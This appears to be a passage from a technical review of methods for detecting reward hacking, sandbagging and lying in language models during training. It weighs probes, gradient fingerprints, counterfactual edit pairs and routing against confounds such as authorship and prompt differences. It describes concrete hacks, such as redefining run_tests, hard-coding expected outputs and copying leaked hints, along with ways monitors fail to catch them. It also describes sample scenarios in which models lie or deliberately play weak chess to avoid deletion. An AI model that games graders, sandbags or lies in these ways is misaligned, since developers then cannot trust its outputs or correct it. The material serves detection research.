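Paraphrasing is an obvious way to make a tie, but Srivastava and colleagues note that it can accidentally change the content. Their main method attaches the two unchanged answers to an unrelated question, so that neither is a good answer. The coding equivalent would be to attach the hack and its edited partner to a prompt whose grader calls a function with a different name. Defining `run_tests` would then have no effect, and both would fail without exploiting the grader.

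### Marks left by the rewriter

Restyling only the hacks would leave the rewriter's style in one half of each pair. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured this problem by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and estimating how much the vowel affected a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero.

GPT-4o rewrote each review to change the first letter, and it also corrected the typos without being asked. One review that started with a vowel scored −7.6 originally and −5.6 after rewriting, so a simple comparison suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the rewritten review to start with a vowel again. It still scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct effect of zero.

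Applied to a detector, the method would turn a hack into clean code, turn that back into a hack, and use the difference

h(rewritten twice, hack) − h(rewritten once, clean)

Both samples now contain the rewriter's unintended changes. Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if these changes don't depend on which way the rewrite goes and their effect on the score adds to the other effects. A rewriter that adds an explanatory comment whenever it writes a hack would violate the first condition. Because both samples are in the rewriter's style, the developer still has to test the direction on the trained model's own rollouts.

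Devbunova's evaluation-awareness experiment has this weakness. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user prompts as benchmark questions but did not rewrite any test material, so every rewritten prompt in the training data had the label "real use". The probe trained on all four groups raised far fewer false alarms on these prompts, but some of that reduction could have come from recognizing DeepSeek's style. Having DeepSeek rewrite the test material as well would check this. The rewritten prompts were also a selected group, because only some user requests can sensibly become benchmark questions.

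### Edits cover only some features

Long before anyone used edits to train probes for misbehavior, researchers tried them on text classifiers. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that negative ones became positive and positive ones negative, without unnecessary changes. The accuracies, in percent, of an older neural network (a Bi-LSTM) and a pretrained language model (BERT) were:

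| Training data | Bi-LSTM, original reviews | Bi-LSTM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original, 1,700 edited | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

Words such as "romantic" and "horror" predicted the rating in the original reviews. Workers had no reason to change these words, so the words appeared equally often with both labels in the combined data, and simple linear classifiers stopped relying on them.

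BERT could tell edited reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, so the edits left traces. But because the workers had edited reviews from each label to the other, those traces were little help in predicting the label. A developer can do the same by turning clean solutions into hacks as well as hacks into clean solutions.

Classifiers trained on edited reviews have an advantage on other edited reviews, so results on new data are more informative. On Amazon product reviews, BERT reached 85.1% when trained on the combined data and 80.0% when trained on the same amount of original data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) later tested edited examples on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Adding them helped no more than adding a similar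 number of ordinary examples, and sometimes made models less robust.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, prove that adding counterfactual edits to the training data can make a linear model perform worse. This can happen when two features both determine the label but the edits change only one of them. In the edited copies, the label flips while the other feature stays the same. Over the combined data, that feature no longer predicts the label, so the model gives it no weight, just as it does with a spurious feature.

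Their experiments support this. A model trained on edits that only insert words was 79.3% accurate on new insertions but 55.0% accurate on edits that add or remove a negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples was 69.3% accurate on the negation edits. With the total number of examples fixed, training on more kinds of edit raised accuracy on another dataset.

If every pair for the LeetCode detector replaced `run_tests`, the detector would detect only that override. It might miss solutions that hard-code the expected outputs, even if a detector trained on unedited hacks would have caught some of them. The pairs need to cover several kinds of hack, and the developer should hold out one kind entirely for testing.

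Larger edits may also help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites with more varied language, which sometimes worked better for sentiment classification than minimal edits made by people. But larger edits leave more room for accidental differences between the two labels.

### Edits for activation probes

Evidence on probes is more limited but points the same way. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* found that existing lie probes tracked likelihood or compliance, then trained a new linear probe on simple facts. The training data also included answers that conflicted with an instruction, which weakened the link between truth and compliance. The new probe passed all three confound tests and separated true answers from false ones better than any of the eight earlier probes.

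*The Illusion of Intent* proposes Contrastive Intent Probing, which applies the idea to harmful requests. It trains a probe on pairs of malicious and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary, so that individual words can't separate them. In a pilot study, it was substantially more robust than standard probes on pairs of this kind. This is promising but doesn't show that the method works on natural prompts, or on reward hacks, where a word such as `run_tests` can be part of the behavior.

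*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) corrected image-model probes that relied on a spurious feature, either by training on edited examples or by projecting out the feature's direction. On the paper's measure of improvement, training on edited examples scored 84.7 on one dataset and 70.6 on another, while projection scored 53.4 and 22.6. The researchers attribute the gap to the model encoding the feature in several directions, so that removing one leaves the others. A language model's activations probably also encode the source of the data in several directions.

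A developer who can't retrain the detector can edit samples at scoring time instead. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, rewrite each text once for every value of a known shortcut and average the classifier's predictions. Under their assumptions, a style s shifts the log-odds by a constant:

λ(s) = log [P(s | bad) / P(s | good)]

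Suppose 90% of the bad training samples and 10% of the good ones were in the teacher's style, and the rest were in the model's own. The shift is then +2.2 for the teacher's style and −2.2 for the model's own. A sample whose true probability of being bad is 0.1 scores 0.50 in the teacher's style and 0.01 in the model's, which averages to 0.26. This average overestimates the probability, but every sample's score is averaged over the same two styles, so the ranking and the AUROC are as good as those of the best predictor that ignores style.

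This works only if each style occurred with both labels during training, because otherwise λ is infinite. It also requires an editor that changes nothing relevant to the label. Every rollout must be rewritten twice, which means 512 rewrites per step in the original LeetCode setup. Matton and colleagues tested the method on text classification by language models, not on activation probes.

### Comparing a model with itself

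Cross-context consistency needs no labeled examples. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues designed it to detect sandbagging. They ask the model several paraphrases of the same question, convert the answers to text embeddings and average the distances between them. They argue that a model that lacks an ability should fail in similar ways each time, whereas a model that pretends to lack it has to choose how to fail and will choose differently.

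All the answers come from one model, so authorship can't separate honest answers from deceptive ones, although it did for the embedding probe. This method is the consistency check mentioned earlier, which caught 67% of the sandbagging with 5% false alarms.

The method is harder to apply to reward hacking. It scores a set of answers to one question, so it doesn't identify which rollout to drop or penalize. A model that has learned one reliable hack may also use it every time, which would make its answers look consistent. Comparing answers might still help find prompts on which the model only sometimes hacks, and those prompts are a good source of matched pairs.

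### When to prefer pairs

Pairs are better when hacks are scarce, problems differ a lot from one another, and tests can confirm each label. They are also better when the developer suspects unrecorded differences. A few dozen pairs may be enough for a difference of means, as long as they include several kinds of hack.

A balanced pool is better once the model hacks often enough to fill every cell with its own rollouts. Those samples contain no traces of editing, and they include hacks that nobody thought to write. It is still worth setting aside natural pairs from these rollouts for testing, each with a hack and a clean answer to the same prompt, because a detector can't rank the hack higher by recognizing the problem, the author or the instruction.

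## Detectors used on training data, and what their controls rule out

Few researchers have run all of these tests on one detector. To help readers judge published detectors, the table lists who wrote the samples under each label, whether the prompts were the same across labels, what determined the label, and which controls the researchers ran for seven methods. Most monitor a model as it learns or writes, while the last two rank examples in existing datasets.

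| Method | Who wrote the samples | Same prompts for both labels? | What decided the label | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient fingerprints (GRIFT) | One checkpoint of the trained model | Same format, different problems | A swapped hint, or GPT-5 | Text embeddings, activations, length, gradient norm |
| Shortcut direction | The trained model | Yes, within each group of rollouts | Whether the code rewrites the tests | Three unrelated directions |
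| Probe in the LeetCode benchmark | For the hacks, models that had already learned to hack | Same three loopholes | The real tests | Varied function names |
| Sparse-autoencoder monitor | A different fine-tuned model for each label | Yes | Which model wrote the text | New models with mixed training data |
| Routing by rules | The trained model | Yes | A rule about the code | The same adapters without routing |
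| Projection difference | The dataset's authors on one side, the model on the other | Yes | No labels, only a trait direction | Filtering and retraining |
| Probe-based attribution | 20 models | Yes, within each pair | GPT-4o's ratings | Random removal, label swaps, steering |

### Gradient fingerprints

GRIFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, turns each response into a short vector and then sorts the vectors into two groups:

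1. **Choose layers.** Compare the activations before and after each layer by cosine similarity, averaged over tokens and samples. Keep the five layers with the lowest similarity, which are the ones that change the activations most.
2. **Compute gradients.** Add LoRA adapters to the attention matrices of those layers, and take the gradient of the response's loss with respect to the adapters' weights only.
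3. **Compress.** Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix to get 1,024 numbers, and scale the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint f.
4. **Cluster and name.** Split the fingerprints into two clusters with K-means, which assigns each to the nearer of two centers. GPT-5.3 then reads the 16 responses closest to each center, and the cluster with more honest ones counts as non-hacking.

With adapters in every layer rather than only some, F1 on a logic task was 73% instead of 83% at the first checkpoint, and the computation took 3.6 times as long.

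With μₕ as the center of the hacking cluster and μₙ as the center of the other, the score is

score = exp(−|f − μₕ|²) / [exp(−|f − μₕ|²) + exp(−|f − μₙ|²)]

Expanding the squares turns this into

score = logistic(2f · (μₕ − μₙ) + |μₙ|² − |μₕ|²)

GRIFT also projects samples onto a difference of means. Unusually, K-means forms the two groups, and the 32 inspected responses only determine their labels. K-means splits the gradients along a large difference, whatever its cause, so the method works when that difference happens to be hacking. On the logic task, a third cluster had appeared by step 25, and F1 fell to 77%.

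Wang and colleagues tested GRIFT on three tasks. In the math and code tasks, the prompt leaks the answer in disguise (for math, as a problem ID). The logic task uses multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test, which the model can get right by guessing. They compared GRIFT with two other methods. CoT-Monitor uses a language model to judge the written reasoning. TRACE, which shares only its name with the TRACE dataset, cuts the reasoning off at several points and checks how early the model can give the right answer.

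On code and logic, GRIFT's F1 was around 80%. TRACE reached about 60% on both, while CoT-Monitor reached about 40% on logic and 10% on code. For math, they also tried to find the hacks from text or activations:

| Method (F1) | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIFT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Clusters of text embeddings | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Clusters of activations | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
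| Linear classifier on activations | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

By step 20, more than 90% of the responses were hacks. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it no longer separated the few honest responses from the rest. Wang and colleagues consider this failure less important in practice because a developer would want to catch hacking earlier.

At the earlier steps, GRIFT's lead over text embeddings suggests that it picks up more than the general content of a response. The linear classifier's score of 0.49 probably reflects a problem with the fitting, and is poor evidence that activations lack the information. Two-cluster K-means also draws a linear boundary, so a well-fitted linear classifier on the same activations should do at least as well as K-means.

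The level of these F1 scores is also hard to interpret, because F1 depends on which class counts as positive. On code, 81% of the responses were hacks at step 300. Labeling every response a hack would score 0.90 if hacks are the positive class, while labeling every response honest would score only 0.32 if honest responses are. A score of 0.80 would therefore be worse than a trivial rule in the first case and very good in the second.

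The published figures give conflicting evidence about whether honest responses are the positive class. On math, the F1 of 0.16 is close to the 0.15 that a detector would get by calling every response honest when 92% are hacks, which suggests that they are. But on code, only 56% of the non-hacking cluster was honest at step 300, which would limit the F1 for honest responses to 0.72. The method's lead over other methods on the same responses is safer evidence than its scores.

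### What a swapped hint measures

One checkpoint wrote all the responses at each step, so authorship can't explain GRIFT's results. This is an important advantage over the experiment with injected hacks, though doubts about the label remain.

For math and code, Wang and colleagues replace the correct hint with a wrong one and run the model again. The original response counts as honest if the new answer is still correct, and as a hack if it is now wrong. This is a sensible test of whether the model relies on the hint, but the result also depends on whether the model could have solved the problem without it. The model can solve an easy problem despite a wrong hint, but when a problem is too hard for it, a correct answer almost has to come from the hint. A detector that only recognized hard problems would therefore agree with many of the labels.

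On the logic task, GPT-5 labels a correct answer a "hack" if the reasoning behind it is faulty. Faulty reasoning is also more likely on hard problems.

Difficulty could easily affect the gradients. A model that is out of its depth is probably less certain of its next token, and improbable tokens dominate a gradient. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare the length and gradient norm of the two groups:

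| Task and step | Label | Responses | Mean characters | Gradient norm (mean ± spread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 5 | Hack | 109 | 1,538 | 0.23 ± 0.11 |
| Math, 5 | Honest | 261 | 1,461 | 0.24 ± 0.12 |
| Math, 10 | Hack | 69 | 1,417 | 0.27 ± 0.09 |
| Math, 10 | Honest | 325 | 1,496 | 0.22 ± 0.09 |
| Logic, 5 | Hack | 226 | 2,382 | 0.33 ± 0.45 |
| Logic, 5 | Honest | 32 | 2,263 | 0.25 ± 0.13 |
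| Logic, 10 | Hack | 201 | 2,223 | 0.36 ± 0.42 |
| Logic, 10 | Honest | 47 | 2,171 | 0.31 ± 0.12 |

They see no clear pattern. That seems right for length, since hacks on math are about 5% longer at one step and 5% shorter at the next. The gradient norms are less reassuring, since the averages on math at step 10 differ by about half a standard deviation. On logic, the hacks' norms vary more than three times as much as those of the honest responses, so the responses with the very largest norms are probably nearly all hacks. GRIFT rescales gradients to remove differences in norm, but the tokens that make a gradient long also affect its direction. A classifier given all these features at once would be a stronger control than a comparison of averages.

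None of these features measures difficulty directly. A better check would be to collect several responses to each problem and calculate the AUROC within each problem, as Jiang and colleagues did for coding attempts. Another would be a baseline that uses only how often the model solves each problem without a hint.

Wang and colleagues also used GRIFT to choose training data. They took a checkpoint from before hacking dominated, sampled responses, kept those with correct answers and discarded the ones that a detector flagged. Then they fine-tuned the checkpoint on what was left. True accuracy, which counts only answers that pass the hint-swap test, was:

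| Training | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with the loophole | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Starting checkpoint | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% |

The test sets contain 440 math and 271 code problems, so GRIFT's selection beat the random one by about 22 math problems (roughly 1.6 standard errors) and 20 code problems (roughly 2.2 standard errors). Its lead over TRACE on math is only about 9 problems.

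The selection was clearly cleaner on math, where 88% of the responses GRIFT kept passed the hint-swap test, compared with 71% for TRACE. But responses to easy problems would also pass this test, and a filter that kept them might help training just as much. Comparing GRIFT with a filter based on the model's solve rate without hints would show what the gradients add.

### Directions and probes on the model's own rollouts

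The shortcut direction has stronger evidence against some of these alternatives. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, a retitled version of the paper with the `minSwaps` example, Wu and Tang (2026) fitted the direction on sentences about topics such as support tickets and customer surveys. The fitting data contained no code, so the direction can't contain the style of a coding teacher. They held out 20 of their 80 pairs for testing, and the direction ranked all 20 correctly.

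On coding rollouts, the shortcut direction separated hacks from other responses with an AUROC of 0.97. Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style, which are placebos like the vampire direction, scored between 0.51 and 0.57, close to chance, as placebos should. Three controls are too few for a formal test, but the gap is large.

Most of the hacks come late in training, so the training step is a possible confound if the AUROC pools rollouts from the whole run. Any direction along which activations drift during training would then also separate the groups. Wu and Tang found that the score stayed flat in a run without the loophole, so ordinary drift isn't the explanation. Changes that accompany hacking, such as sloppier solutions, could still contribute. Calculating the AUROC within each step would test this. Many of the hacks also end by printing that all tests passed, so scoring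 honest solutions that print the same message would be useful.

The training experiment provides a different kind of evidence. Let z be a rollout's shortcut score, standardized within its group. In the more successful version of the penalty, a rollout with a positive z has its reward r changed to

r′ = r · [1 − α · logistic(z)]

A hack with z = 1 normally gets a reward of 3.5. With α = 1 it gets 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. With α = 2 it gets −1.6. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hack rate dropped from 84.0% to 24.9% when α rose from 1 to 2. Without the penalty, its hack rate was 99.9%. The share of LeetCode problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, not far below the 15.2% it reached when trained without the loophole. Llama-3.2-3B's hack rate fell from 78.9% to 15.1%.

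Wu and Tang compared this penalty with other interventions, but not with a penalty based on a control direction, which would probably have failed. A direction unrelated to hacking would place about half of the hacks below their group's average, where they would keep the full reward of 3.5, so the model would still benefit from hacking. The penalty works only if hacks score higher than other rollouts that the same model wrote for the same prompt. Its success is therefore fairly good evidence that the direction tracks hacking or something closely tied to it.

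Wu and Tang describe the score as a projection of the activation at the prompt's last token, but this can't be right, because that activation is identical for every rollout in a group. Every z would be 0 and there would be no penalty. The effect is large, so their code presumably uses tokens from the response.

The probe of Wong and colleagues is a logistic regression on activations at layer 34, with a validation AUROC of 0.99. They fitted it on three different loopholes so that it couldn't rely on the prompt, and varied the name of the test function so that it couldn't rely on the name `run_tests`. These controls address the prompt and vocabulary, but they may not rule out an effect of authorship. Models that had already learned to hack wrote the bad responses, while the activations came from the original model. If the original model also wrote the good responses, the probe could have learned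 to recognize text from a different model.

They then used the probe to penalize rollouts in three training runs. Each run had 51,200 rollouts and at most 3 hacks, and the probe's accuracy was 80%. With so few hacks, nearly all the errors must have been false alarms, so the false alarm rate was about 20%, four times the 5% they had aimed for. The probe therefore performed worse on the training rollouts than its AUROC suggested.

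This probe outperformed a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, under which one run ended in hacking. Wong and colleagues found this striking and suggest that the probe may detect precursors of hacking. A simpler explanation is that the reward for hacking depends on how many hacks a monitor misses, not on its overall accuracy. The simulated monitor misses one hack in ten at random. A hack earns 0.5 if caught and 3.5 if missed, so it earns 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 3.5 = 0.8 on average, more than an honest failure. A probe that misses almost no hacks leaves much less reward for hacking, even if it raises many false alarms.

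### When a program can check for the hack

Even a detector that tracks hacking may be unnecessary. In a small experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a grader that also accepted one particular wrong answer. The model didn't discover this until the prompt included the wrong answer as a hint, along with an example of copying it. It then learned to copy the hint within about five steps.

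A probe on the model's activations detected the hacks with an AUROC of 0.998, but checking whether the answer matched the hint detected all of them. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. With shuffled labels, the probe scored 0.54, so it had learned real information about the hacks, but only information that was already visible in the output. Before the model had written anything, when an early warning would have been useful, the probe scored 0.565.

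The researcher also tried to produce a better-disguised hack by rewarding only answers that showed several steps of working. The model solved the problems honestly and never learned to fake the steps. The researcher concluded that hacks tend to be either obvious from the output or too rare for training to reinforce.

That isn't a general rule, though it may be true of a very small model on easy arithmetic. In the math task of Wang and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model used leaked answers while writing plausible reasoning, and CoT-Monitor's F1 was at most 43% early in training. The activation detector of Jiang and colleagues also still worked after hacks had changed enough to defeat a word-based classifier. For the known LeetCode hack, though, searching the code for a new definition of `run_tests` takes less work than using any probe and is easier to verify.

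### Labels that coincide with a model

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor that scores each token as a model writes it. They fine-tuned two adapters on the same base model, a "hack" adapter on School of Reward Hacks and a "control" adapter on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They recorded activations as both adapters answered the same prompts, then converted the activations into features with sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each activation using a small number of active features. They then trained a logistic regression on these features to predict which adapter the activations came from. The monitor averages the regression's output over tokens and four layers, and reports a hack if the average is at least 0.5.

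The label is therefore the source, and the imbalance in the mixing formula is 1. Using the same prompts prevents the classifier from relying on the question. But the adapters may also differ in tone, answer length and anything else that distinguishes the two fine-tuning datasets. A different network computed the activations for each label, so the classifier could succeed even on identical text.

The main test used new adapters fine-tuned on data containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking examples. The monitor's average output rose with the share of these examples, which would be expected whether it detects hacking or resemblance to the hack adapter.

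Wilhelm and colleagues also compared the monitor with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. For the mixed adapters, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. A monitor could get such scores by giving every answer from an adapter the same label. For example, if GPT-4o labeled 82% of an adapter's answers as hacks, a monitor that labeled all of them as hacks would have an F1 of 0.90.

The mixed adapters could easily settle the question. Any adapter that produces both hacks and honest answers holds the source fixed, so an AUROC calculated within it would measure detection of the behavior. It would also help to repeat the control that Lin and colleagues used for sandbagging, training the same kind of classifier on two adapters fine-tuned on different harmless datasets.

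### Ranking data that someone else wrote

When a developer fine-tunes a model on an existing dataset, most or all of the data is off-policy. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced a score for this situation, called the projection difference. For a prompt x with a dataset response y, the model also writes its own response y′, and the score is

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where a is the average activation and v is a direction for a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, credit the earlier work with showing that the method can identify data that will give a model the trait.

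As in a matched pair, the subtraction cancels the effect of the prompt but not of the source. The dataset response is always off-policy and the model's own is always on-policy, so the score contains all of v · σ, where σ is the source shift from the mixing formula. If one author wrote the entire dataset, this adds the same constant to every score and the ranking doesn't change. With several authors, the ranking can change. For example, if showing the trait adds 1 to the score and one author's style adds 2, a harmless response by that author outranks a harmful one by an author whose style adds nothing.

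Comparing whole datasets raises the same problem. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two corpora that implant the same false facts in different ways, and reports that one scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The trait directions had separated held-out examples perfectly, but that didn't settle what the difference meant. The researchers could not distinguish between two possible explanations, and they would not expect the same signal from a corpus written in another way.

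The source shift is partly useful for predicting what training will do. Kowal and colleagues show that the projection difference roughly approximates an influence function, which estimates how training on an example would change the model. Fine-tuning on someone's text teaches the model that person's style. If the style lies partly along v, the activation along v should rise, but the model may not behave any worse, and the only way to find out is to retrain it.

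Kowal and colleagues ran this test on four datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code. They removed the highest-ranked examples, fine-tuned the model again and had a language model judge how "evil" it was. The projection difference worked well when the data resembled the test questions, but was less reliable than influence functions on math mistakes. A simpler version, v · a(x, y), which leaves out the model's own response, sometimes failed completely on the math data.

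Half of each dataset was harmless and half was misaligned. Any score that distinguished the two halves would pass the test, even if it reflected only an incidental difference in how the data was made. Ranking examples within the misaligned half would be a harder test.

A separate experiment used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, which has no separate set of deliberately bad examples. A model trained on all the data had an evil score of 2.3 and an instruction-following score of 67. Training on only the 5% that the simpler version ranked as safest lowered the evil score to 0.8 and left the instruction-following score unchanged. This is better evidence that the direction tracks the trait, though writers may still differ in both style and content.

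### When removing a source works better

Goodfire found a case in OLMo 2 7B where both the detector and the source could be tested. The model was trained with DPO, which uses pairs of responses to make the accepted one more likely than the rejected one. After this training, the model complied with harmful requests it had previously refused, as long as they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

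For 150 such requests, the researchers subtracted the activations for the earlier model's refusal from those for the later model's answer, and averaged the results into one vector. They then scored each training pair by the cosine similarity between this vector and the difference between the accepted and rejected responses. The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt but usually come from different models, since 20 models contributed to the dataset, so any score can partly reflect a difference between the source models.

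They retrained the model after three different changes to the 378,000 pairs:

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected labels of those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair that involves any of four models | 84% |

Removing data by source had the largest effect, but the comparison isn't a fair test of the detector. If the 20 models contributed equally, excluding four of them would remove about 37% of the pairs, or 139,000, more than four times as many as the first method removed. The researchers also chose the four models using rankings of individual pairs, by counting how many of each model's accepted responses ranked near the top. Source and behavior are correlated in this dataset because some models comply with harmful requests more often.

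Other evidence suggests the score does track compliance. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complies and the rejected one refuses, while the five lowest-ranked pairs show the reverse. Adding the vector to the earlier model's activations made it comply with harmful requests, but only when they included a formatting instruction. A vector for one author's style would be unlikely to have such a specific effect.

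Goodfire also retrained after removing random pairs. This control shows that the choice of pairs matters, but not whether the detector adds anything beyond knowing which models wrote them. To test that, the random pairs would need the same mix of models as the high-scoring ones.

### Interventions that work without a detector of hacking

A training method can also suppress misbehavior without detecting it. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such a method in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, using the same kind of math task with leaked answers. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples and found the main directions in which its weights changed. During reinforcement learning, they allowed updates only along these directions and never scored individual rollouts.

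With ordinary training, the reward from the flawed grader approached 0.9 within about 50 steps, and the true reward fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data. With updates restricted to one direction per weight matrix, hacking did not become dominant within 400 steps, and the true reward stayed at about 0.51. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the clean directions. But restricting training this severely would probably delay hacking whichever directions they chose, so the method also needs a placebo, such as restricting updates to the same number of random directions.

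Data filtering can also work for unknown reasons. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses influence functions to find examples that raise or lower a model's rate of misalignment. Retraining confirmed that the selection worked, but the researchers found no convincing explanation of what the selected examples had in common. The influence scores correlated somewhat with how wrong and how assertive the advice was, but selecting directly by those two qualities worked less well. The most influential examples also differed between models.

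The routing experiments of Ward and colleagues avoid the problem of a misleading direction, because in reinforcement learning their flags come from rules about the code. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles with three possible hacks, and their rule caught only one, in which the model replaces the test with one that always passes. When they penalized the flagged rollouts, the model switched to another hack and used it in about 26% of its answers. When they routed the flagged rollouts to a separate adapter and deleted it, hacking of all kinds fell nearly to zero. The control without routing left a hacking rate of about 22%, so the flags made a difference. Routing the same number of randomly chosen rollouts would show how much of that difference depends on the flags being correct.

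Source is a concern again in their experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which they fine-tuned on agent transcripts from Terminal-Wrench. They flagged a random fifth of the hacking transcripts. Afterward, when they explicitly told the model to hack, it hacked on none of the 99 test tasks, compared with about 30% for the untrained model and about 80% for the version without routing. But the agents in Terminal-Wrench had hacked because of a similar instruction, so the deleted adapter may have learned to follow that instruction, or to write like an agent that had received it, as well as to hack.

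If the honest transcripts came mostly from agents without the instruction, flagging transcripts by source could have worked as well as detecting hacks. Ward and colleagues could test this by flagging transcripts from agents that had the instruction but did not hack. If deleting the adapter still removed the hacking, the result would not depend on a detector that recognizes hacks.

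## Transfer to new cases once the source is held fixed

A detector can still fail when one model wrote all the samples. In the reward hacking run without injected samples, even a direction fitted on correctly labeled rollouts detected hacks only moderately well. Research on lie detection is more informative here because it covers many kinds of lies, so researchers can test a detector on kinds missing from its training data.

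### Detectors trained on a model's own lies

Deception probes often score near chance on datasets they weren't trained on, possibly because they learned from off-policy lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which Anthropic published in August. They got open models to lie in 12 settings, collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families, and trained some of the same models to judge whether they had lied.

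In one setting, a model playing a family's spokesperson denies a criminal conviction that it confirms when asked neutrally. In others, a model picks a bad chess move to stay under a rating limit, agrees with a user's mistaken opinion, or gives a false account of how it chose an answer. To label an answer, the researchers asked the question neutrally and took the reply as the model's belief. They then asked again under pressure and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with access to the correct answers and changed about 25% of the labels.

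Each detector is a Gemma-3 model fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter, not a linear probe. It receives a transcript and a question such as "Did you lie?" and predicts a single token, A for yes or B for no. The detectors were trained on half of the lie types and tested on all of them. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

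Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and further training did not close the gap. Combining more types of lie in the training data did not help either. Detectors worked on new types of lie mainly when they resembled the old ones on the surface. For example, training on cases where a model denied being able to handle ASCII text helped with deliberately bad chess, which also involves feigned inability, but training on factual lies did not help with roleplay.

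On-policy lies are therefore not enough to produce a general lie detector. The study doesn't show how much they help, because it has no comparison that changes only the source of the lies. The researchers also added some off-policy data from existing datasets, hoping more variety would improve transfer.

### Prompts that differ between truths and lies

As with system prompts that call for honesty or deception, the prompts could give away the label here. In the examples that Hopkins and colleagues published, the prompts differ in every pair:

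| Setting | Prompt for the truthful answer | Prompt for the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The model is a chess AI rated above 1800 | The model will be deleted if its rating exceeds 1200 |
| Password cracking | The model is an automotive security expert | The user wants to get into their boss's email |
| Explaining an answer | Plain multiple-choice options | A star beside a wrong option |
| Public relations | A short question about a conviction | A long message asking about rumors |

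A detector that learned to recognize threats of deletion would do well on new chess transcripts but be useless on public relations ones, which is the pattern the researchers found. In the mixing formula, the imbalance in authorship could be zero while the imbalance in prompts is close to 1.

The examples don't show how common this was in the full dataset. Every model also gave some honest answers under pressure, which would weaken the link between prompt and label. The trained detectors often missed false explanations, which is hard to explain if the star revealed them. To settle the question, the researchers could sample several answers to each pressured prompt and calculate the AUROC within each prompt.

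Hopkins and colleagues suggest three other explanations. One is that the model has no access to the cause of its own answer. The star may influence its choice while a separate process writes the explanation, so the model lacks the information to answer "Did you lie?" Untrained models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied, which is consistent with this explanation. But the explanation fits factual lies less well, since the model gave the true answer when asked neutrally.

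Another possibility is that some of the labeled lies are reflexes. A model with little confidence in its answer may go along with the user, and a detector trained on such cases learns to spot agreement. GPT-5's review changed 46% of the labels in a setting that tests whether a model judges a message differently when the model appears to have written it. The last explanation is that the pressured prompt changes what the model believes, so its answer isn't a lie.

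### When the label is uncertain

The last two explanations draw on *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025). They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system acts because of the effect on someone's beliefs. A poker player, for example, bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to a stick insect, which misleads predators without any plan.

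A dog that whines at the door to go out and play may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Changing the circumstances can help distinguish these explanations. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously skeptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Researchers can vary a model's prompt in the same way, but then they have to know how the new prompt affects the model's beliefs.

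Roleplay makes this harder. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from MASK, the benchmark that also supplied the factual and roleplay settings for Hopkins and colleagues. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide. Gemini's reply included stage directions such as "I snap to attention", which suggests that it was writing fiction. In another test, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under most questioning, so it may have believed this.

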